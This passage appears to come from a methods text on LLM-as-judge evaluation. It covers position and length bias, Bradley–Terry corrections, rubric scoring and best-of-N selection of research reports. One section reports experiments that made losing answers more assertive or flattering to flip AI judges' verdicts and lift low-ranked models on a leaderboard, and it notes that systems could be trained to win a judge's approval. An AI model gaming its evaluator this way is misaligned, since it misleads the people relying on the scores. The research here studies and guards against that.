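Suppose a judge prefers C to D in 60% of duels. If the verdicts are independent, a majority vote will name C more often as the number of trials grows:

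| Trials | Chance that the majority names C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |

The extra trials measure only how the judge leans. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) notes that the accuracy of the vote also depends on whether the individual verdicts lean toward the correct answer. If D is better, a vote over 25 trials will name the wrong report 85% of the time. Repetition also misses errors that come from the prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that repeating a fixed prompt measures only the random variation in the model's output, because the wording never changes.

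Yagubyan's estimates of how many trials an evaluator needs have the same limitation, because they take the judge's own majority over 50 trials as the correct answer. A single trial matched that majority 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90% and 11 trials 95%. On the 15 questions with the most flips, it took 15 trials to reach 90%. Yagubyan recommends a minimum of 10 trials, with 20 for published comparisons and 50 for high-stakes decisions such as releasing a model.

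Fifty trials are hard to justify when the judge finds two reports nearly equal. They may show that the judge picks C 54% of the time, but a second judge could easily favor the other report. It is often enough to record that the first judge has no firm preference.

A majority vote also loses information because it treats a result of 26 to 24 the same as 50 to 0. Keeping the share of wins is better. A 60% share corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points regardless of the number of trials, whereas the 73% in the table would rise with more trials even if the judge and the reports stayed the same.

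### Where an extra call helps most

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separated the sources of variation in judges' scores. Five language models answered 80 two-part questions ten times each, and the same five models scored every answer from 1 to 10. The variance of one model's average score is

σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/nm + σ²(residual)/nmK + (σ²(judge)/K) × (5 − K)/4,

where n is the number of questions, m the number of answers to each and K the number of judges. The last term disappears when all five judges take part, because the formula measures error against the average of the whole panel.

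For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the estimated variances were 0.634 for questions, 0.076 for regenerated answers, 0.564 for the residual and 0.339 for judges. An evaluator with 80 questions, one answer to each and one judge makes 80 calls. The formula shows what another 80 calls would achieve:

| Use of 80 more calls | Variance from questions, answers and residual | Variance from judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
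| None | 0.0159 | 0.339 | 0.355 |
| Score the same answers again | 0.0124 at best | 0.339 | 0.351 |
| Score a new answer to each question | 0.0119 | 0.339 | 0.351 |
| Add 80 new questions | 0.0080 | 0.339 | 0.347 |
| Add a second judge | 0.0124 | 0.127 | 0.140 |

The figure for scoring the same answers again is a best case. Each judge scored each answer only once, so the residual combines variation between calls with the judge's consistent tendency to score particular answers higher or lower. Repetition reduces only the variation between calls.

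A second judge helps most when the aim is an accurate absolute score. It matters less for a ranking, because a judge who is equally lenient toward every report doesn't change their order. Excluding the variance due to the judge, new questions halve the variance, new answers reduce it by 25% and repeated scores reduce it by at most 22%.

But some differences between judges affect rankings. As a judge, Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first, while the full panel ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues simulated evaluations with five calls per question. When one randomly chosen judge made all the calls, its top model differed from the panel's in 51% of simulations. When the five judges took turns, the figure fell to 20%. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) also reports that the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of one judge.

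These estimates come from scores for chatbot answers, and the balance could differ for research reports. A system that searches the web again on each run may produce more varied reports. New questions also require more work, since every system has to write a new report before the judge can compare anything. Someone who wants the best of six existing bus reports doesn't need new questions or reports. Once a few repeats have shown how consistent the first judge is, they would benefit most from using extra calls for a second judge or a reworded prompt.

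### Fixed, random and balanced order

The effect of order is easiest to calculate in log-odds, the logarithmic scale for strengths in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the judge's true preference for C over D is 0.4, so C would win 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or 60%, of duels if order had no effect. If the judge also adds 0.85 for whichever report comes first, C's log-odds are 0.4 + 0.85 = 1.25 when it comes first and 0.4 − 0.85 = −0.45 when it comes second.

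| How the evaluator presents C and D | C's share of wins | C's apparent lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of order | 60% | 69 |
| C always first | 78% | 217 |
| C always second | 39% | −78 |
| Equal numbers in each order | 58% | 58 |

A fixed order can therefore reverse the result. This is especially harmful in a round robin that lists reports alphabetically, because A comes first in all five of its pairs and F in none. If all six reports were equally good, A would win 70% of its duels with this judge and F would win 30%.

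Position bias does less harm when every system is compared with the same opponent in the same position. Ayyagari always put the fixed reference model's answer first, so any preference for the answer shown first worked against all ten ranked models. This could lower their win rates without changing their order much.

Randomising the order for each duel removes the advantage on average, but in a small sample one report can still come first much more often than the other. In six duels between C and D, C has an 11% chance of coming second at least five times. Its expected share of wins is then 45% or less, although it is the stronger report. Running three duels in each order prevents this. In this example, it also reduces the variance of C's win share by about 15% compared with six random orders.

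An evaluator who wants to rank systems doesn't need to run both orders on every question. With 200 calls for two systems, the evaluator could run both orders on 100 questions, or run one duel on each of 200 questions and put each system first on half of them. Both designs balance the order, but the second gives a more reliable ranking if the preference varies from question to question. The second design also requires twice as many reports, and the evaluator can't see which verdicts a swap would have reversed.

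### When the two orders disagree

Suppose the judge compares C and D once in each order. Using the same preference and bonus, and treating the two verdicts as independent, the possible results are:

- C wins both duels: 30%
- D wins both duels: 14%
- the report in first place wins both times: 47%
- the report in second place wins both times: 9%

The verdict reverses in 56% of cases, and the evaluator has to decide how to count these.

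Giving each report half a win produces the 58% in the earlier table, slightly below the true 60%. Recording a tie has the same effect if the analysis counts a tie as half a win for each report, as Ayyagari's does. In a model that estimates how often ties occur, however, the many ties may make C and D look close, even though most of them come from the judge's preference for whichever report comes first.

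Discarding the reversed pairs has the opposite effect and exaggerates C's lead. C wins 30 of every 44 remaining pairs, or 69% using unrounded counts, which corresponds to 139 Elo points. C's odds among these pairs are the product of its odds in the two orders, so the log-odds add up to 1.25 − 0.45 = 0.8. The order bonus cancels, but 0.8 is twice the true preference of 0.4, and an ordinary win rate or Bradley–Terry fit does not halve it. Discarding the pairs also removes more than half the data.

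How the evaluator scores reversed verdicts can change the ranking. Suppose report X plays ten pairs, winning four in both orders and getting reversed verdicts on the other six, while report Y wins eight in both orders and loses two. If each reversal counts as half a win, Y leads by 80% to 70%. If the evaluator discards reversals, X leads by 100% to 80%. Half wins are the safer default, and publishing the number of reversals alongside them shows how much of the ranking depends on this choice.

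### Adding order to the model

Even when both orders are used equally often, C's log-odds come out at 0.34 instead of 0.4. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this loss. Let D be the difference between the first and second report's chances of winning when the two are equally good. For small differences in quality, averaging the two orders multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D². In the example, the chances are 70% and 30%, so D is 0.4 and the factor is 0.84. For a judge that picks the first of two equal reports 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36.

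With one judge and balanced orders, this rarely changes first place, because all the gaps shrink. It matters more when an evaluator combines judges. BT-sigma, Qian and colleagues' method for estimating each judge's reliability, averages both orders before it fits the model. A judge with a strong order bias then seems to respond weakly to quality and may get too little weight.

Liu and colleagues therefore add a term for order:

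log-odds that judge k prefers the first report = γₖ(s₁ − s₂) + βₖ.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the first and second reports, γₖ is how strongly the judge responds to a difference in strength, and βₖ is its bias toward the report shown first. The full model also has terms for length and for whether the judge and the writer come from the same model family.

The researchers fitted the model to 65,208 published verdicts from four datasets. Adding the order term reduced prediction error on unseen questions by 14% to 23%. In one dataset, the predicted and actual loss of sensitivity for 15 judges had a correlation of 0.99. One DeepSeek model chose whichever answer came first more than 99% of the time when it judged the same pair in both orders. Its estimated response to quality was zero even after the correction, so an order term can't make every judge useful.

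When ranking six older chatbots, the statistical model without an order term put Anthropic's claude-v1 first. Adding the term put GPT-4 first and made the full ranking match one based on human votes. Only the top two chatbots changed places, so this is a small test of whether the correction improves rankings.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a similar order term and work out when the data can separate it from quality. Showing one pair in both orders is enough, provided the comparisons connect all the reports. A single order per pair can also be enough if the comparisons form a suitable loop. Suppose A is shown before B, B before C and A before C, and the first report in each pair wins with log-odds of 0.85. If only quality mattered, the log-odds of A beating C would be the sum of those for A beating B and B beating C, or 1.70. The observed 0.85 fits three equally good reports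 and a bonus for first place. Ayyagari's design has no such loop because it compares the ten models only with the reference, so a bonus for first place would look the same as a stronger reference.

This reasoning assumes that the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how strengths add up. Showing the reports in both orders makes the estimate depend less on that assumption.

Cai and colleagues also show that averaged verdicts don't quite fit the Bradley–Terry model, because averaging shrinks small and large gaps by different proportions. With a bonus of 0.85, a gap of 0.4 shrinks by 16% and a gap of 3 shrinks by 10%. Their method therefore estimates each judge's bonus and uses the corrected strengths.

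To test models that account for order, *DIAL* collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every pair judged in both orders. It then used five order-sensitive judges to create an unbalanced version of the data, with only 5% of comparisons in the swapped order. A model that ignored order and pooled the judges became much worse at predicting human votes, while the models with an order term remained stable. Removing the effect of order still doesn't make a judge agree with people on quality, so *DIAL* also uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the results.

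### A swap test on children's stories

No More Marking, an organisation that runs comparative judgement assessments for schools, tested the effect of order using 48 stories by ten-year-olds. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated 398 comparisons that teachers had already made. Swapping the order of the stories changed 23% of its decisions. The model tended to favour the second story, so an evaluator can't assume that any order bias will favour the report shown first.

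No More Marking attributes the changes entirely to order because the model ran at temperature 0. But other models change some verdicts even at temperature 0. In *CompareDR*, repeating a duel without a swap produced roughly half as much inconsistency as swapping the order. Repeating the 398 comparisons in their original order would have shown how much of the 23% came from chance.

The organisation contrasts this with its human judges, who chose the script on the left in 51% of more than 37 million decisions. People therefore have almost no overall preference for one side. But the human and AI figures measure different things. The 51% figure doesn't show how often a teacher would reverse a decision after a swap, because a judge can reverse often in both directions and still choose the left script half the time.

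### Interleaving two counselling sessions

Changing how the judge reads the texts can reduce the effect of order within each duel. *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models as counsellors. Each model held sessions of 40 to 50 turns with 100 simulated clients. An AI judge, DeepSeek-R1, then compared the sessions in a Swiss tournament, which pairs models with similar records, and judged every match in both orders.

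When the judge read one full session after the other, the first session won 56.8% of comparisons and the second won 37.5%. When the judge instead read the sessions in alternating stages (stage 1 from model A, stage 1 from model B, stage 2 from B, stage 2 from A, and so on), the shares were 47.4% and 46.0%.

The original shares don't quite support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that swapping alone is not enough. Swapping puts each model first equally often, but it can't change how often the first one wins, so the 56.8% would remain even if the matches were perfectly balanced. Interleaving helps because fewer verdicts depend on order, which leaves fewer reversals and makes each duel more informative. The change in shares also doesn't show whether the judge became better at recognising good counselling.

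Interleaving suits these sessions because they follow the same five clinical phases. Research reports rarely have matching sections. One bus report might begin with costs and another with winter performance, and cutting them into alternating pieces would make their structure harder to judge. Interleaving is more practical when a judge compares reports on one criterion at a time. The evaluator can then pair the passages on purchase price, for example, and alternate which report comes first from one criterion to the next. Judging readability would still require comparing the full reports in both orders. Interleaving may also add little with a judge that reverses few verdicts after a swap, such as GPT-5.5 in *CompareDR*.

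## Length and style: preferences that more duels do not remove

Showing every pair in both orders balances position bias but does not reduce a preference for long reports. The longest report is the longest in either order and in every repeat, so it keeps its advantage. In *JudgmentBench*, the length-reversal experiment linked about two thirds of the preference advantage to length.

*OSCAR* and *DIAL* estimate position bias from the duels and subtract it. This doesn't work for a length or style preference when the duels are between a fixed set of texts. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that no number of such duels is enough to estimate the preference.

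### Different explanations for the same wins

Their model extends the Bradley–Terry model with one term for length and one for order:

log-odds that the first report wins = (θ₁ − θ₂) + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the true qualities of the reports shown first and second, x₁ and x₂ are their lengths, c is the judge's preference for length, and κ is the bonus for being shown first.

Now take any number δ. Add δ times its length to the quality of every report, and subtract δ from c. The right-hand side becomes

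(θ₁ + δx₁) − (θ₂ + δx₂) + (c − δ)(x₁ − x₂) + κ.

The δ terms, δ(x₁ − x₂) − δ(x₁ − x₂), sum to zero, so the log-odds are unchanged for every pair of reports and every value of δ. Very different sets of qualities therefore predict exactly the same results, and no record of wins and losses can distinguish between them.

Suppose bus report C is long (x = 1) and D is short (x = 0), and C wins 60% of their duels with the orders balanced. That corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4, which could arise in several ways:

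| Explanation | Quality of C | Quality of D | Preference for length, c | Predicted wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is better | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| C and D are equally good | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| D is better | −0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 60% |

A thousand more duels would measure C's share of wins more precisely but wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict the same share. Adding more reports doesn't help either, because the quality of each new report is also unknown. The duels measure only the sum θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality. Position bias is easier to measure because the same report can come first in one duel and second in the next, but its length is fixed.

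Xu and colleagues checked the result on verdicts from four open models in 48 pools of 16 to 80 texts. They moved c by up to 1 in either direction, refitted all the qualities and measured how far the log-likelihood of the verdicts fell. A fall of 3 nats, the unit used here, would make the verdicts about 20 times less probable under the model. The fall was 0.0000 nats in every pool, although the largest pools had 26 times as many duels as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this outcome, so the test confirms the calculation but adds no separate evidence.

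### Thirty answers about the Moon

To see how much damage a length preference does, Xu and colleagues created texts of known quality. They built pools of 30 short answers to a request for an overview of the Moon. Each answer combined six statements from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Exactly five answers in each pool were entirely true. About half the answers were terse. In the others, every statement came with an extra clause that sounded authoritative but added no information. They assigned the extra clauses so that wordiness was almost uncorrelated with quality.

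Fifteen AI judges said which of two answers was more accurate and complete, for every pair in both orders, or 870 duels per pool. The measure was top-five recall, the share of the five true answers that the fitted ranking placed in its top five. The table compares an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking with one corrected for wordiness and order, for nine of the judges:

| Judge | Pools | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
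|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the first five judges, all cheap models. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are individually statistically significant, because the other three judges had too few pools for the test. Taking a majority vote over both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, left these judges' average recall at 0.61.

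The correction doesn't contradict the proof, because it adds an assumption that the duels can't test, namely that quality and wordiness are unrelated. In effect, it treats nearly all of the difference in average apparent quality between wordy and terse answers as bias. The assumption was true here because the researchers had made quality and wordiness unrelated.

Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, already had perfect recall, so the correction could not improve it. They may still have preferred longer answers. An entirely true answer would drop out of the top five only if a judge's preference for length outweighed at least one false statement about the Moon. A weaker preference could still decide a duel between two accurate research reports.

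The kind of extra text also matters. When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o mini chose the more elaborate one every time, but it marked down answers padded with obvious filler. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), some of the five judge models favoured longer answers even when the extra text was filler, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler. All five usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

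A judge can therefore pass one test for length bias and fail another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in 21 judges, using duels between chatbot answers. The largest bias was only 0.010, for GPT-4o mini, yet this is the model that always chose the more elaborate Moon answer. The researchers warn against generalising from their one prompt and one measure.

### When the longer answer is better

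Correcting for length does harm when longer outputs really are better. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores, and the correction lowered recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven chatbot answers to each prompt, it lowered top-two recall from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence of harm, because the reference rankings came from GPT-4 and may be biased towards detailed answers.

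Xu and colleagues also simulated judges with a known bias and varied the correlation between quality and length. As the correlation rose, the correction helped less, and past a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60 it did harm. The threshold was lowest when the judge's bias was weak or the pool was small. It was 0.22 with 15 texts, and a pool of six bus reports would be even smaller.

A good report on electric buses may be long because it works out the costs of charging equipment and depot alterations that a shorter one ignores. An automatic length penalty would then penalise useful work. But an evaluator who doesn't adjust for length assumes that the judge rewards the extra content rather than the extra words. The evaluator needs more information to choose between the two approaches.

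### Trusted labels and rewritten reports

A small set of pairs for which people, or a much stronger judge, have decided which text is better can help determine whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues propose applying it only if the corrected ranking agrees with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested the rule by drawing many random sets of labels from 60 pools. With five labels, it wrongly applied the correction in two of 6,000 trials, and with ten or more it never did. But in trials where the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 59% of the time with 40 labels, and average recall was 0.76, compared with 0.85 for always correcting.

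Collecting 40 labels takes much longer for research reports than for short answers about the Moon. Labelling 40 pairs of reports would take about 11 hours at the pace of Hwang and colleagues' experts, and another expert might disagree with many of the labels. The six bus reports form only 15 pairs, and if people labelled them all, they wouldn't need the AI judge. The method makes more sense for a company that uses the same judge on hundreds of similar questions and can reuse one set of labels.

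The other remedy is to write the same content at two lengths. The two versions are equal in quality, so only the preference for length and the order bonus affect the judge's choice between them, and balancing the orders removes the bonus. Suppose someone condenses C without changing its quality, and the judge prefers the original in 73% of duels. Then c is the log-odds of 73%, or 1.0. Only the last of the three explanations for C's 60% win rate against D fits that value, so D is the better report.

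In the 48 pools, every text had a terse version and a wordy one. Once Xu and colleagues gave both versions the same quality, the duels did contain information about c. Over the same range of values as before, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 nats in pools with eight pairs and by 172.7 nats in pools with 40.

It is difficult to change a report's length without changing its quality. Adding empty clauses to a list of statements leaves its accuracy unchanged, but cutting a research report from 5,000 words to 3,000 may remove useful detail or make the report clearer. Either change would mix length with quality again in the duel, so a person needs to check the condensed version. Rewriting several reports is also safer, because a judge may react differently to extra background than to extra caveats.

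An evaluator can also avoid the problem by comparing only reports of similar length, since the length term disappears when x₁ and x₂ are equal. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) grouped research reports on the same question whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, not counting web addresses. On 160 such pairs, seven general-purpose language models picked the report with the higher reference score 75% to 92% of the time. AI judges can thus rank long reports without a length cue, although the test was easier than it might have been because the reference scores also came from AI judges and the researchers removed cases in which human reviewers completely disagreed with them. Evaluators also can't use this method to compare a system that always writes 8,000 words with one that always writes 2,000.

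In a small tournament, a stronger judge may be the simplest remedy. In the Moon experiment, GPT-5.1 found all five true answers for about $0.42 per pool. Research reports are much longer, so each duel would cost more, but an evaluator with six reports needs far fewer duels.

### Attractive features planted on purpose

Features other than length can also sway a judge. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that duels are more vulnerable than single scores to any irrelevant but attractive feature. They tested an assertive tone, dense and wordy language, and flattery. The judges, two small and two larger open models from the Llama and Qwen families, compared answers in pairs, in both orders, and also scored each answer alone from 1 to 7.

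The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions with answers from six older models. The researchers first recorded which answer each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to add one of the features, under instructions not to change facts or correct errors. For example, "There were 15 people who got on the bus" became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus". The researchers counted how often the judge now preferred the rewritten answer:

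| Feature added to the losing answer | Preferences reversed in duels | Preferences reversed in single scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Dense, wordy language | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The difference between duels and scores is large and appeared with all four judges, but the planted features may not have caused all of it. Three different features produced almost the same reversal rate, so some of the effect may come from the rewriting itself, which was done by o3-mini, a stronger model than those that wrote the originals. A neutral rewrite would have shown how many verdicts changed without an added feature. The experiment also measured only departures from the judge's first preference, so it doesn't show which verdict was right.

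Another test did have right answers. GPT-4 wrote responses to prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a number of paragraphs or a required keyword, and the judges had to assess only whether a response followed them. When two responses followed all three and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. The judges declared a tie in just 2% to 7% of duels, but when they scored each response singly, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When Tripathi and colleagues gave a more assertive tone to a response that broke one or two instructions, the larger judges became much worse at choosing the correct response in duels, while their single scores were about as accurate as before.

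That last result is the best evidence for single scores, because it shows they could still detect a real fault. The tie rates are harder to interpret, because a coarse scale gives equal scores to texts that are equally good but also to many that are not, such as the three bus reports that tied at 90%. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), an experiment on AI judges of speech, shows the same insensitivity. One judge preferred the louder version of a recording in 59% of duels, although its single scores showed no difference.

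Tripathi and colleagues also tried to manipulate a leaderboard by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. When they recalculated the Elo ratings, the models rose sharply in the ranking based on duels and moved less in the one based on single scores. The single-score ranking was harder to manipulate but still appeared wrong, since it placed GPT-4 among the low-ranked models in a pool that also contained Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, two much weaker early models.

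### Exam questions turned into duels

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found much less cause for concern. They had 10 to 27 language models give free-text answers to the questions in each of five benchmarks with known answers, on subjects from school mathematics to graduate-level science. An AI judge without the answer key compared pairs of answers to the same question and picked the one it considered more likely to be correct. The researchers ranked the models by fitted Bradley–Terry strength and compared that ranking with the models' actual accuracy. They also had the judge mark each answer alone as correct or incorrect, again without the key.

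With OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b as judge, the Kendall correlations with the accuracy ranking were:

| Benchmark | Duels | Answers marked singly |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.24 |

On four of the benchmarks, duels and single marks both put more than 90% of model pairs in the right order. Single marks did slightly better on all four and needed fewer judgements, since there were roughly two to five times as many duels as answers. Duels did better only on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts on which the judge got 4.9% of questions right. A judge that doesn't know the answer may still notice which of two answers looks more reliable. But this advantage didn't hold for every judge, since Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked the models better on SimpleQA when it marked answers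 singly.

In about 58% of the duels, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. The ranking from these duels alone still correlated with accuracy at about 0.68. One reason was that less accurate models more often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. Penalising echo therefore helped the judge rank the models correctly.

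An experiment on 500 pairs confirmed that echo affects the verdict. Adding it to answer A lowered A's chance of winning from 65% to 29%, and adding it to B raised A's chance to 81%. The effect almost disappeared when only one of the answers was correct, although there were only 108 such pairs. Echo also makes an answer longer, so extra length doesn't always win duels.

Remeli and Hardt then added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry model, and the rankings changed little. Unlike the model for Moon answers, theirs can estimate a length preference from the duels, because it gives each language model one strength across hundreds of questions and each language model's answers vary in length. But the estimate also assumes that a language model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. If a language model writes more on questions it can answer better,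 the estimate will count some of that quality as the judge's preference for length. An evaluator could use this method to rank systems on many questions, but not to rank six reports on a single question.

### Why a planted style does more harm

The results of Tripathi and colleagues and of Remeli and Hardt are compatible because a style that appears at random has a different effect from one that always favours the same system. Suppose X would win 60% of duels against Y if the judge considered only content, but the judge decides 30% of duels on style. If each system has the more attractive style half the time, X wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%, or 57%. Many individual verdicts are wrong, but X still comes out ahead. If Y always has the more attractive style, X wins 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, and more duels make the wrong ranking look more certain.

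In the outputs that Remeli and Hardt collected, some surface features also indicated which model was better. Adding an assertive tone to weak answers breaks that link. A developer could do this unintentionally by training a system to win an AI judge's approval. Remeli and Hardt note that they did not test models optimised to win duels.

Neither experiment used long research reports. Tripathi and colleagues used short chatbot answers and judges that are now old, and Remeli and Hardt used exam questions, where a judge can often tell that one answer is wrong. Two reports on electric buses may both be accurate but differ in judgement and emphasis, like the pairs on which echo had a large effect. The accuracy rankings show that duels can work when systems write in their usual way and questions have definite answers, but they provide little evidence that duels work for polished reports.

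### Longer reports under a rubric

Scoring reports one at a time, like comparing them in duels, can't separate quality from a judge's preference for length. If a judge's score equals quality plus c times length, then adding δ times its length to each report's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every score unchanged. A rubric can still make c smaller. For example, once a report has given the price of an electric bus, another paragraph on the price earns no more points on that item.

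But a longer report has room to meet more rubric items. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.20 to 0.28 between length and score for Google's and OpenAI's reports. Google's reports averaged about 7,500 words, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800, and the three systems' scores followed the same order. Sharma and colleagues think longer reports score higher because they cover more criteria, not necessarily because the judge favors long text.

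*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on reports. The study graded 980 reports by ten AI systems using 8,160 yes-or-no checks drawn from professional financial reports. For the same task, a report twice as long scored about 6.4 points higher out of 100 with a DeepSeek judge and 4.0 points higher with a GPT-6 judge. With either judge, this difference was larger than the gap between the systems in first and seventh place.

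*RubricAtlas* then tested whether padding could raise a score. It lengthened 30 reports by 40%, using either irrelevant text or duplicated paragraphs, and found no detectable gain with either judge. With so few reports, it could rule out only gains of more than about 3 points, which is close to the 3.1-point gain predicted from the relationship between length and score. Irrelevant and repeated text is also the easiest kind of padding to recognise. In the Moon experiment, GPT-4o mini penalised obvious filler too, yet always preferred the more elaborate wording. *RubricAtlas* did not test empty elaboration that stays on the subject, so it doesn't show whether the kind of wordiness that misleads judges in duels would also raise rubric scores.

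Two ways of adjusting these rubric scores for length give conflicting results. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports and had the highest average score. It stayed first when the researchers adjusted all scores statistically for length. But when they compared only reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other, Claude scored higher in 52% of its pairs, while GLM-5.3 scored higher in 60% of its pairs. Neither method is clearly right, because each makes a different assumption about how the systems would have scored at another length.

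Length bias looks like less of a problem when judges grade short exam answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had AI judges grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5 wrote more than twice as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and had almost the same average score, 0.875 against 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded coverage rather than length.

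Equal scores support that conclusion only if the two models' answers were equally good. If Claude's were slightly worse, a small bonus for length would produce the same averages. For most questions, the rubrics also included the official answer, which research rubrics lack. Removing that answer made the judges less reliable, but removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference.

Writing the same content at two lengths can also test a rubric, and the result is easier to interpret than a duel's because the judge scores each item separately. Suppose the original version of bus report C passes the item on winter range and a condensed version fails it. A person can check whether the condensed version omits the figure, which would be a real loss, or whether both versions give the same figure and the longer discussion around it swayed the judge.

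## Choosing the best of many reports: shortlists, round robins and shorter tournaments

Deep research systems can write many reports on one question, so someone often has to choose the best. MaRGen, a system from researchers at Amazon and two Japanese institutes, queries a sales database and writes a six-page market report in about seven minutes for roughly $1. It can also write several reports from the same prompt and return the one an AI judge picks as best.

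In *MARGEN*, Koshkin, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of judging 20 such reports. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written the reports, scored each one on its own from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including how well the data supported the conclusions and how feasible the recommendations were. It also compared every pair of reports several times.

The single scores bunched between 6.5 and 8.25, and their correlation with the duel results was 0.43 (95% interval about −0.02 to 0.73). Two people also scored all 20 reports one at a time, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.6 with the duel results (95% interval about 0.21 to 0.82). The intervals are wide because there were so few reports.

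Koshkin and colleagues used duels for the rest of their work because the narrow range of single scores might hide differences in quality. But scores in a narrow range can still rank reports well. If a judge gives one report 7.75 and another 7.50 every time, the quarter point is enough to separate them. Single scores fail when reports tie, or when the gaps between scores are smaller than the judge's variation from one grading to the next.

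### Good scores overall, poor choices on one question

A judge's scores can agree fairly well with quality overall and still be a poor guide to which answer to a question is best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg used 5,000 questions from chatbot users, each with four answers by Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 over all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same question.

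The overall correlation is higher because some questions get better answers than others. Differences between questions made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge that gives low scores to all the answers to a hard question raises the overall correlation, but this doesn't help choose between those answers.

Landesberg measures the value of a choice by its recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick).

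GPT-5's single scores recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. They identified the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers on its 0–100 scale and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same question.

Duels broke most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, single scores tied 59.8% of the time and duels tied 3.9% of the time. Recovery was 21.1% with single scores and 61.2% with duels. In the 3,662 pairs where the single scores tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 chose the better answer about 78.5% of the time when it saw both answers together.

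Duels lost their advantage when Landesberg ran full round robins of four answers. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, recovery was 26.2% from single scores and 12.3% from duels. With GPT-5, it was 79.8% and 68.6%, and the duels used about twice as many tokens. These trials covered only 100 and 40 questions. GPT-5's 79.8% is nearly four times its result on the 5,000 questions, so the small sample was probably not typical. Still, it makes sense to try both methods on a few pools before relying on duels.

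The trial pools should contain reports of similar quality. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer to each question, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart.

### Three gradings each, then a round robin of six

To choose the best of 20 reports, an evaluator can grade each one three times and then hold a round robin among the six highest scorers. If each pair duels three times in both orders, this takes 60 gradings and 90 duels. Those 150 calls to the judge are 13% of the 1,140 needed for a round robin among all 20.

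The risk is that the first stage removes the best report. How often this happens depends on ρ, the correlation between rubric scores and true quality among reports on the same question. If both are normally distributed, the chance that the best of 20 reports reaches the shortlist is approximately:

| Places on the shortlist | Judge calls in all | ρ = 0.27 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
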